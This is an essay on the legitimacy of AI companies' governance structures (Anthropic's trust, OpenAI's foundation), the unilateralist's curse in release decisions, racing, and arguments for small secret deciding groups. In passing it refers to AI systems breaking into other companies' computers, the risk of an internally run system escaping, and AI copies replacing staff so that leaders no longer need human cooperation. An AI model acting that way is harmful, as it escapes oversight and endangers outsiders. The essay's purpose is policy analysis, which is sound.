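For three years, outsiders could not tell how secure Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of an older charter, concluded that the trust's Class T share would last forever unless the trust chose to convert it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

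Both could be right, because they concern different documents. The charter creates the share, and a separate trust agreement governs the body that holds it. Safeguarding the share in the charter does not protect it if the agreement lets other people change the trust. loops found no override in the charter in force just before the flotation and inferred that the agreement, which was still secret, must contain one. Bilanz reported in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, that the trust's terms were still undisclosed on 22 October. Rijo reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) that Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements four days later as exhibits to its registration statement.

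Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. That would give the Class E shares, which vote on little else, an important role. It would also limit the founders, who would need the support of people who might quit or protest if they thought the company was becoming reckless. But employees often hold shares and owe their jobs to the managers the trust is supposed to restrain.

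In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its clear legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The employees may have been right about Altman, but the episode suggests that a trust's power to appoint directors depends partly on whether the staff will accept what those directors do. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test of such a structure comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

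Calling the trust "powerless" now looks too strong. It can elect most of the board, and its Class T share, unlike the founders' share, has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone, but describes it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

### Trustees who choose their successors

Anthropic and the trust's lawyers defend the trust as a way to protect the company's mission from pressure for profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangements "insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic", and that the company wanted directors to have the right incentives at "key junctures" with consequences far beyond the company. Those junctures include branch points. Trustees chosen by investors would have reason to favour profits, and trustees chosen by the founders could hardly restrain the founders.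 Letting trustees pick their own successors avoids both problems.

Letting trustees choose their successors protects them from pressure, but it also shuts out everyone else. Democracies protect some officials from pressure too, but they don't usually let those officials choose their successors. When Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve, a President had nominated him, the Senate had confirmed him, and Congress could rewrite the mandate it had given the bank. He got his present position from the trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. He may use the same good judgement in both jobs, but the public's elected representatives gave him his power only at the Federal Reserve, where they could also take it back.

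Self-selection can also keep out dissenters, because trustees tend to appoint people whose judgement they respect, and these are often people who agree with them. If all the trustees thought that building advanced AI quickly and carefully was safer than leaving it to others, they might never appoint anyone who thought that nobody should build it. A public vote would at least give someone with that view a chance to win a seat. Trustees could deliberately recruit dissenters, but they don't have to.

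### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later added a business under the non-profit's control. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the non-profit the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors.

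This gives the foundation power over the whole board, whereas Anthropic's trust chooses four of seven directors. The foundation also has a safety and security committee that can require the company to hold back a model. That power is much closer to a veto at a branch point than any Anthropic's trustees have. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and ignore shareholders' returns. This removes the balancing problem from the decisions where it would matter most, although directors still have to decide what the mission requires.

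The foundation and the company are less separate in practice than on paper. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Like Anthropic's trustees, the foundation's directors choose their successors.

OpenAI's arrangement does give public officials a role. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the restructuring and obtained the commitments on safety before letting it go ahead. Both are elected and can go to court if a charity abandons its purpose. Anthropic was never a charity and has no equivalent oversight. But the attorneys general enforce charity law for the people of two states, and that power doesn't extend to choosing how much risk a foundation's mission justifies.

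### Four questions for each structure

| Source of authority | Who grants it | Over whom | For which decisions | How it can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to balance | Delaware's legislature, and the shareholders who adopt the charter | The company's directors | All board decisions | Shareholders can change the charter |
| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic, by amending its charter | The directors it elects | Electing and removing four directors | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
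| The founders' share | Anthropic, through the charter it adopted for the flotation | Other shareholders | Most shareholder votes and three board seats | It ends when fewer than three founders remain |
| OpenAI's foundation | The non-profit that already controlled OpenAI, after two states' review | The company's directors | Electing and removing directors, holding back models | The two attorneys general can go to court |

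None of the entries under "over whom" extends beyond the company. The structures give some insiders authority over other insiders, and that authority may be sound. A director whom the trust removes can't complain that nobody authorized it. But none of these arrangements gives anyone the right to put outsiders at risk, such as someone in Lagos whom the company's next model endangers.

Delaware's legislature is the most democratic body in the table that has granted anything. But it represents about a million people, roughly one in 8,000 of those alive, and it authorized only a type of company, the public benefit corporation. Warby Parker, the eyewear company, is one too. An AI company's charter is no more evidence that Delaware's voters accepted a risk of extinction than Warby Parker's is.

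### From beneficiary to authority

A duty to benefit humanity can still seem to bring some authority with it. The thought runs roughly like this:

1. The company's charter binds its directors to benefit humanity.
2. So the directors act for humanity.
3. So they are entitled to decide for humanity.

The word "for" changes its meaning between the second step and the third. Acting for people can mean acting for their sake, as someone does who leaves money to a hospital, or acting in their name, as a lawyer does who accepts a settlement for a client. The charter commits directors to act for humanity's sake, but the conclusion requires them to act in its name. A charter can name a beneficiary without the beneficiary doing anything. Humanity granted no authority when Anthropic's founders wrote their charter, so it has none to withdraw if the directors ignore the charter.

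Ordinary trustees have authority even though the beneficiaries never chose them, because that authority comes from the person who owned the property. A grandmother can leave her house in trust for a grandchild, and the trustee may then rent it out or sell it without asking the child. This gives the trustee power over the house but not over the child. In the same way, Anthropic's owners can place control of the company in a trust, but they can't give the trustees authority over other people's safety, because the owners never had that authority themselves.

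Humanity has less power over Anthropic's trust than a beneficiary has over an ordinary trust, because a beneficiary can sue a trustee who steals or neglects the property. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim and has no legal beneficiaries, so someone else must enforce it. The trust's lawyers wrote that the company could do so, as could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough.

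The purpose in Anthropic's charter, to develop advanced AI responsibly, also takes for granted that the company should develop it, which humanity might want to decide. Trustees could conclude that a particular model was too dangerous, and perhaps that the company should stop for good, since the directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company affects. But the founders chose the purpose, and Lovely's objection applies to the charter as much as to Amodei's essays, since a democratic process would start by asking whether to build the technology. In its filing, Anthropic calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be, but that doesn't answer Estlund's question of what makes them boss.

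Giving people money doesn't give a company permission to endanger them either, because they can accept the money without agreeing to the risk. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, which might make donations or send money directly to particular groups of people. The board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The first contribution was 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the flotation price, or $8.57 for each person alive. A gift like this could be part of the fair exchange of risks that Hansson describes. But the company wholly owns the fund, the shares carry no ordinary votes, and the people who might receive the money have no right to demand it.

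Anthropic's trust exists only to make a powerful company behave better, and it deserves credit on those terms, but it does not give the company a right to decide for humanity. A defender could reply that Anthropic has never claimed that right. The company still makes decisions that endanger outsiders, whether or not it claims a right to.

### Publishing the rules

Both the filing and the trust agreement are now public. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. Anthropic goes further by making its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) available to everyone and publishing it annually. The report assesses the company against five goals, including legal backing for safe practice across the industry, and ends with a commentary from the trust.

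*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a law article about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, distinguishes transparency from democratic legitimacy. Publishing the constitution lets people see and criticise the values the company has chosen, but gives them no part in choosing them. The same distinction applies to a corporate charter, since people can know what powers it gives a company without having agreed to them.

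Transparency is still worth having, because people can't contest an arrangement they don't know about. The trust's critics can now look up terms they spent years guessing at. But Anthropic published the agreement when it wanted to sell shares, more than three years after it created the trust. The people the trust was always supposed to protect got the information then because investors needed it. And in the *Public Benefit Report*, the company chooses the goals, judges its own progress and picks the examples. ABC News quotes experts who think Anthropic has wide leeway over how to measure whether it benefits society.

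### What charters do well

A charter can make it easier for a company to turn down money. Amodei delayed the training of Anthropic's next model ten days after the flotation closed. An ordinary company could probably have done the same, since American courts rarely second-guess a short delay that managers can defend as good for business. A halt of several years would be much harder to defend that way, but the directors of a public benefit corporation could justify it by the danger to outsiders. Because the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote and the trust elects most of the board, investors could not simply vote in new directors, whether the founders wanted to halt or to hurry.

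A charter gives authority over the company's own staff, money and machines, which is enough for a pause but not for deploying a system that might kill people outside the company. A charter could therefore require the trust's approval for dangerous deployments while leaving the board free to stop at any time. OpenAI's safety committee comes close to this arrangement. Anthropic could adopt it by giving its trustees a direct say over deployment, though they would then need their own staff and expertise.

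Charters can also give outsiders some control. The British government holds a special share in Rolls-Royce, which makes jet engines and the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines, and the government must consent to certain changes to the company's rules. An AI company could issue a similar share to a public body, or let one appoint some of its trustees. Voters would then have a way to replace the people who hold this power, which a statement of purpose cannot give them. If one government held the share, citizens of other countries would still have no say, and its veto would not apply to the company's competitors.

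## Why several independent deciders act too often: the unilateralist's curse

A special share or a strict charter can restrain one AI company, but several companies are close to building the same kind of system. Suppose five of them each consider a release carefully, with everyone's interests in mind. Four decide against it, but the most optimistic one goes ahead. Everyone has to live with the result, so that company has in effect decided for all five.

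When any one of several well-meaning actors can take an action alone, somebody takes it too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. One of the paper's examples is a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859. Plenty of other people could have done so before him. He thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they became one of the country's worst agricultural pests.

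### How the arithmetic works

Let v be the true value of an action to everyone, counting benefits as positive and harms as negative. Each of N actors has an estimate of v that equals v plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the action is harmful, with v = −1. A single actor goes wrong only if the error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. Call that probability p. The chance that at least one of N actors makes the mistake is

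1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>,

which comes to 58% for five actors. If a majority of the five had to agree, the harmful action would go ahead only 3% of the time.

| Number of actors | Harmful action goes ahead if any one can act | Harmful action goes ahead if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 0.7% |

Each actor in the model is as likely to overestimate the value of acting as to underestimate it. The group acts too often because the highest estimate determines whether it acts, and the highest of five estimates is usually too high. In a majority vote, the middle estimate determines the outcome.

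The advantage of letting anyone act is that good actions are rarely missed. An action with v = +1 fails to happen only if all five actors misjudge it, which occurs about one time in 10,000. A group that fears missing a good action more than taking a bad one might therefore accept the curse. That would be a strange choice at a branch point, because a company can usually go ahead the next year if it was wrong to wait, but may not be able to undo an action it was wrong to take.

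If all five actors must agree, any one of them can block a good action by mistake, and an action worth +1 fails 58% of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A unanimity rule is therefore a poor remedy, because it blocks good actions as often as the rule that lets anyone act allows bad ones.

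### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy. Under this principle, people who can act alone and want what is best for everyone should make themselves less likely to act alone, or to block others alone, by enough to cancel the curse. Their paper describes three ways to do this.

The actors can first pool their evidence. If the five companies averaged their estimates, the average would be wrongly positive only 1.3% of the time. But companies may not want to share what they know, some facts are dangerous to share, and people often disagree even after seeing the same evidence.

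Each actor can instead correct for the curse privately, by acting only if they estimate the action's value to be well above zero. In one of the paper's examples, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, the best cut-off for four actors is +1. With that cut-off, the chance that someone takes an action worth −1 falls from 50% to about 9%, but the chance that all four pass up an action worth +1 rises from almost zero to about 6%.

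Finally, an actor can defer to the group in practice while keeping a private opinion, or in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow existing laws and customs or hold a majority vote. An actor who can't communicate with the others can imagine how such a vote would go and act on the result. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, helps because it leaves only one decider.

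### Ellsberg, Galileo and the rabbits

Bostrom and colleagues themselves write that it is "not at all clear" that the world would be better off if people had always followed the principle, because mavericks began much of what we now count as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam, when most people with access to them would presumably have voted to keep them secret. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), added that Galileo should perhaps have obeyed the Church, an implication it called "embarrassing".

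They offer several replies. We may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the others. The curse may have helped earlier societies by offsetting their excessive deference, in which case it would help less today. And Ellsberg might have won an imagined vote if the voters had included the American public. This last reply changes the principle substantially, because it gives the vote to the people affected by the action instead of those able to take it.

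*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, gives the historical record more weight than they do. People already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to lawsuits and prison, and the essay argues that a general principle of conformity would only add to it. Its heroes include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false in 1983.

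These cases don't tell us much about releasing a dangerous AI system. If Semmelweis had been wrong, some doctors would have washed their hands unnecessarily, with little harm done. Tubman's opponents were protecting their own property, so she was not an outlier in an honest disagreement about the common good. Petrov held back, so his case is a better precedent for stopping alone than for launching alone. The essay allows for more caution with weapons technology, but says that the dangers there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor. AI differs on both counts, because experts disagree about the danger and the people running the companies mostly believe they are doing good.

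Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions usually keep the problem under control. He imagines a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. He says she should pass it on, even though many competing researchers could do the same, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. He argues that the curse matters most where there are no such safeguards, as with extreme but unlikely disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. His example of all three was future AI. He exempted the AI of 2016, but that exemption is hard to extend to systems that have broken into other companies' computers.

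### What the other four know

Perfectly rational actors would suffer less from the curse, because they would consider when their own choice makes a difference. If another company will release a similar system anyway, one more release changes little. The choice matters only if everyone else holds back, and their restraint is evidence that they have seen something worrying.

Suppose an action is equally likely to be good or bad, and each actor's evidence points the right way 75% of the time. An actor with favourable evidence who ignores the others will think the action has a 75% chance of being good. But if four others have each looked and found unfavourable evidence, the chance is less than 4%, so she should hold back. If all five reason like this, however, nobody ever acts, and she can no longer infer the others' evidence from their inaction, so she has reason to trust her own again.

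The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed the same puzzle for juries in 1998. In a solution like theirs, an actor with favourable evidence should act only some of the time, in this case about 43%.

| Rule for five actors | Harmful action goes ahead | Good action does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own evidence | 76% | 0.1% |
| Each allows for what the others' inaction means | 43% | 14% |
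| One actor decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| A majority decides | 10% | 10% |

As the number of actors grows, the chance of a harmful action rises towards 100% if they follow only their own evidence, but levels off at about 42% if they take one another into account. The curse in its full form therefore depends on a failure of reasoning. But even five very clever actors who can't communicate make more mistakes in total than one of them would alone, and nearly three times as many as a majority vote would.

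Real people fall somewhere between the first two rows. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports results from a 1994 auction experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman. In a version designed to produce the winner's curse, people bid 3.78 on average when the rational bid was about 3. In a version with no curse, they bid 2.03 when the rational bid was 2, so they did well when they didn't have to work out what winning would reveal. Companies with a lot of practice can do better. Kenneth Hendricks and colleagues found in 2003 that oil companies bidding for American offshore leases seemed to allow for the curse. But those companies had bid many times and found out each time how much oil was there, while an AI company that misjudges a system like Agent-4 may not get another chance.

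### When everyone makes the same mistake

AI companies' errors are surely correlated, because their researchers read the same papers, run similar tests and move between companies. If their errors were identical, all five would be right or wrong together, and a harmful action would go ahead 16% of the time whatever the voting rule. With a correlation of 0.5, at least one of the five would err 41% of the time and a majority 11%. Correlation therefore makes acting alone less dangerous, and voting less useful, than in the basic model.

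A reader of the essay on mavericks gives an example of the second problem. If 90% of people take their opinion on a topic from the same guru, a large majority can reflect only one person's view. The reader suggests that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", so that a vote combines some independent opinions.

Shared optimism among the companies is worse than shared random errors, because it makes some company more likely to take a harmful action and a majority vote less likely to block it. Suppose everyone overestimates the value of an action by 1 on average. An action worth −1 then looks neutral to the typical company. At least one of five would take it 97% of the time, and a majority would approve it half the time. Shared optimism is likely, because people who think nobody should build superintelligence rarely run companies that are trying to build it.

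OpenBrain's committee has the same weakness. Its ten members have read the same memo, and several of them run the same company, so their errors are not independent. If they were, six or more members would support an action worth −1 in only about two of every thousand votes. A six-vote majority is therefore much weaker evidence for an action than it would be from independent members. The committee's vote also doesn't bind DeepCent, which can make its own mistake two months later.

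### Releasing alone and pausing alone

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, makes a decision for everyone, because anyone can copy them and the company can't take them back. Running a system internally is also a decision for everyone if the danger is that the system escapes. The number of actors who can take such steps is growing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes open-weight models in China closing the gap with American ones and spreading advanced capabilities beyond any single company's or government's control. With 20 capable actors, someone would take an action worth −1 about 97% of the time.

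A company that pauses stops only itself. If it has been too pessimistic, a competitor can supply the missing product a few months later, but no company can make up for another's disastrous release. A company considering a release therefore has more reason to distrust its optimism than a company considering a lone pause has to distrust its pessimism.

The usual objection to one company pausing alone is that it achieves too little. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation the company wanted, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the passage with approval. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives rough estimates from a model of three competing companies, which assumes a 75% risk of catastrophe if they all race. If one company almost stops its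 capability research, the other two slow down a little and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule made all three slow down as much as that company, the risk would fall to 6%.

The lone company achieves about a quarter of what the common rule would. That is a lot for one company, but most of it comes from assuming that each company creates a third of the danger and removes that third by stopping. If the danger came mainly from whoever reached the most powerful systems first, stopping alone would do less.

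*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a forum post, argues that this sort of calculation leaves out the political effect. A company that stopped for three months and let outsiders check would put enormous pressure on its rivals, some of whose leaders have said they would stop if others did. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports something a little like this on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the four biggest companies all endorsed one within nine hours. But endorsing a slower pace is much easier than keeping to it. And the more effectively a pause gets rivals to follow, the closer it comes to a veto over the whole industry, so a company that expected to be followed would have to worry about its own pessimism after all.

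A joint pause can suffer from the curse twice. If the pause needs all five companies and is worth +1, at least one of them will wrongly refuse to join 58% of the time. If the pause does begin, and one company resuming work would lead the others to resume, then any company can end it alone. When resuming is worth −1, at least one company will resume too early 58% of the time.

### Racing against one's own judgement

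The argument so far assumes that the companies honestly disagree about what is best. Much of the evidence from 2026 points to a different problem, in which they keep going even though they agree that the pace is unsafe and aren't overestimating v. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had said in a petition that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone.

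In Gan's model, the companies race even though they make no errors. They do so mostly because they fear losing the market to a rival, and because each bears the full loss from arriving late but counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. As a result, a racing company will accept another month's delay only if it removes 33 times as much danger as the same companies would require under a common rule. The multiple falls to about 7 if the risk at full speed is 25%. The risk of catastrophe also rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. Shared evidence or humility would not lower these figures, so racing is a different problem from the curse, although the two look very similar.

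One way to tell a racer from a cursed optimist is to ask whether the company would stop if it could verify that the others had stopped. A company that says no thinks the work is worth doing, and it may be the cursed optimist. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause in those circumstances, which makes it a racer by its own account. A vote among racers wouldn't help much without inspections and penalties, because all of them could vote to stop and then carry on in secret.

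The two problems can also make each other worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an actor who believes it is safer than its rival. The worse this actor thinks a catastrophe would be, the sooner it launches, so that it launches before its rival. Every company can sincerely believe it is safer than its rivals, though they can't all be right. But better evidence of danger can sometimes end a race between countries. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a moratorium serves a government's own interest once it judges that the possible catastrophe outweighs its expected gain from racing.

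### Why a cartel would pass the test

The curse is a good reason for companies to stop making these decisions separately. It is not an argument for democracy, because the model does not depend on who the actors are or whether anyone authorized them. If one of five chief executives, chosen arbitrarily, decided for the whole industry, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 58% to 16%. A merger of the five companies would have the same effect. A majority vote among the five executives would reduce the chance to 3%, though the rest of humanity would still have no vote.

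The model also assumes that an action has the same value for everyone and that people can only be right or wrong about it. A vote among executives would average out their errors about the facts, but it would leave out the interests of people who stand to gain and lose different things from the executives, such as farmers in Malawi.

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of three capable actors favour an action, but nearly all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They suggest that polling everyone might be morally better, but they leave the question open. In their 2013 draft, they also worried that the principle could help groups that are already too powerful. Their example was a cartel of mafia bosses, which is less dangerous to everyone else if any boss who dislikes a plan withdraws.

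Four subscribers to AI services made a similar complaint in court in September 2026. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the four companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. The subscribers object to a private deal that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't mind if a company slows itself down, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation (*Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, Fortune, 2026).

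Their stated injury, a less valuable subscription, is trivial next to a risk of extinction. A cartel that only ever paused would need much less authority than one that released dangerous systems. But the same agreement would let its members decide together when to start again. They would then be choosing a risk for everybody, using power that no outsider gave them or could take away.

American law makes such a deal hard to reach. Felstead explains that courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the agreements' purpose. The Supreme Court once rejected an argument by engineers that competing on price would endanger public safety. The promises, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove in court that an agreement existed. He notes that the problem would largely disappear if a statute required the companies to stop.

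A statute would also come from elected legislators. But it would apply in only one country, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws can recreate the curse among countries, because the country whose government rates an action most highly is the most likely to allow it. If five legislatures each assessed a system whose true value was −1, and were as error-prone as the companies, at least one would permit it 58% of the time. A company that could move its data centres would need permission from only one.

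## Speed and secrecy as reasons to keep the deciding group small

Legislatures could stop companies from making these decisions separately, but they are usually slow and debate in public, which gives people who want a small group to decide two arguments. The argument from speed is that the danger from an AI system, or a rival's lead, can grow faster than the public can make up its mind. The argument from secrecy is that open discussion would show rivals how to build such a system, or show attackers how to break into it. The two arguments often appear together, but sometimes only one applies. Decisions during a flood are urgent but can be made in public, while a ten-year weapons programme may be kept secret even though there is time to deliberate.

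Alexander Hamilton appealed to both speed and secrecy in *The Federalist 70* (1788), one of the essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He wanted a single president with no executive council, because "Decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" come more easily to one person and get harder as a group grows. But he was writing about carrying out laws and fighting wars. In a legislature, he thought, speed is "oftener an evil than a benefit", since disagreement makes people more careful and checks the majority. He also wanted the president to depend on the people and answer to them.

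Hamilton's argument therefore supports leaving a decision to OpenBrain's committee only if the decision is more like fighting a battle than making a law. Switching off an escaping system meets that condition, but choosing how much risk of extinction everyone should bear is much more like making a law.

### A secret calculation before the Trinity test

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller told a small group at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air, starting a reaction that could spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that the reaction would die out because the burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. The scientists tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945 at the Trinity site in New Mexico. Shortly before the test, Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues bets on whether the bomb would ignite the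 atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy the world or only New Mexico. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was watching, and the flash was so bright that he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

Teller and two colleagues set out the calculation in a report dated August 1946, more than a year after the test. They concluded that a runaway reaction was unlikely, but that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and good experimental data were lacking. The report stayed secret until the 1970s.

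The physicists were right that the bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. But the need for speed doesn't explain why so few people made that judgement, because they had three years to consult others. Some of the final hurry was diplomatic. Germany, whose bomb project the Americans had feared, had surrendered in May, and President Truman wanted a result in time for his conference with Stalin at Potsdam, which opened the day after the test. A delay would still have done harm, since the war with Japan was killing thousands of people every week.

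Secrecy explains the small group better than speed does. If the physicists had asked colleagues around the world about burning nitrogen, Germany might have guessed what they were building. But without mentioning a bomb, officials could have asked how small a chance of destroying the world has to be before a government may run an experiment. Nobody did, so Arthur Compton had to set his own limit of 3 in a million. The secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, was passing it the bomb's design, so Stalin knew about the weapon before most members of Congress did.

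Fewer people can catch a mistake in a secret calculation. In 1954 physicists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, assuming that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. They were wrong, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had predicted. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Outside reviewers might also have missed the error, but they couldn't check the calculation because it was secret.

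### One president and thirty minutes

A US president can order a nuclear attack without the agreement of Congress, the defence secretary or any general. An aide carries a briefcase containing the attack options, the president confirms his identity with codes on a card, and the military sends out the order. Two officers must then act together to launch a land-based missile.

The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told his generals not to drop another atomic bomb without his permission. Speed became the main justification for sole authority once Soviet missiles could reach the United States in about thirty minutes. By the time officers had detected an attack and briefed the president, he might have ten minutes or less to decide.

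Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of literature, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that letting a president launch nuclear weapons alone is incompatible with democracy. In her account, the US Constitution requires people to consent to war at two stages. Congress must first debate and declare it, and then large numbers of citizens must be willing to fight it. Soldiers can refuse or desert, so it is hard for a government to continue a war they don't believe in. A president with nuclear weapons can skip both stages. Scarry cites Richard Nixon's remark that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead within 25 minutes.

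Conscripts in past wars consented to very little, so Scarry may overstate what the second stage achieved. But leaders did need the cooperation of many people, and AI could remove that need. For example, if copies of Agent-4 did all the work of OpenBrain's employees, the White House could ignore the protests that save the chief executive's job in *AI 2027*.

Defenders of sole authority reply that it protects the people it leaves out of the decision. If Congress had to vote before the president could retaliate, an enemy might try to destroy both Congress and the missiles before the vote. An enemy who expects immediate retaliation is less likely to attack. Defenders can add that voters choose a president knowing about this power, and that Congress has paid for the weapons for decades.

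Deterrence is a good reason to allow quick retaliation, but a much weaker reason to let one person start a nuclear war. When nobody is attacking, there is usually time to ask Congress, and Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed a law that would require a president to do so before any first strike. Even retaliation need not always be immediate, because submarines are hard to find and their missiles would probably survive a first attack. The ten-minute limit comes largely from keeping other missiles in fixed silos and planning to fire them before they are hit.

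The deterrence argument is harder still to apply to AI. A nuclear missile can deter an enemy without leaving its silo, but a company benefits from a dangerous AI system mainly by running it, which also creates the danger. A threat also deters only people who know about it, so a government that kept its most powerful system secret to stay ahead of China couldn't use that system to deter China.

### How fast is too fast for a legislature?

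METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete half the time. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the horizon on METR's mainly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. After t months at that rate, it grows by a factor of

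2<sup>t/3.6</sup>.

The table shows how much the time horizon would grow during several kinds of decisions. The 30-day review comes from a June 2026 executive order, which asked companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the resulting system amounts to licensing.

| Process | Time taken | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
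|---|---|---|
| The US bank rescue law of 2008, from proposal to signature | 13 days | 9% |
| OpenAI's training pause in 2026 | 2 weeks | 9% |
| US government review before a model's release | Up to 30 days | Up to 21% |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | At least 6 weeks | At least 30% |
| A law that takes a year to pass | 12 months | 10-fold |
| The European Union's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | About 1,800-fold |

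The last row is the best case for leaving legislatures out, because a law that arrives three years later can't sensibly regulate a particular AI system. But the first row shows that legislatures can also act quickly. Fearing that the banking system would collapse, Congress passed a $700 billion rescue in under two weeks, even though the House of Representatives rejected the first version. Laws made this quickly can be bad, as Hamilton feared, but a small committee can also make bad decisions when it hurries.

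A company's lead over its rivals sets another deadline. A company that is two months ahead can pause for two months before a rival that never slows down catches up. Passing a law in 13 days would use about a fifth of that time, while passing one in a year would take six times as long as the lead. Cotra wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another. If their lead over less careful developers is also only a few months, the speed argument rules out a bill that takes an ordinary year to pass, but not a short hearing and a vote.

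The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

AI may be less capable in ordinary work than on METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on those tests with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. The length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time is 33 times as long in the test-based estimates as in OpenAI's data. At METR's rate of growth, AI would take about 18 months to close that gap, which is long enough to pass many laws.

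Other evidence from inside a company suggests there is less time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

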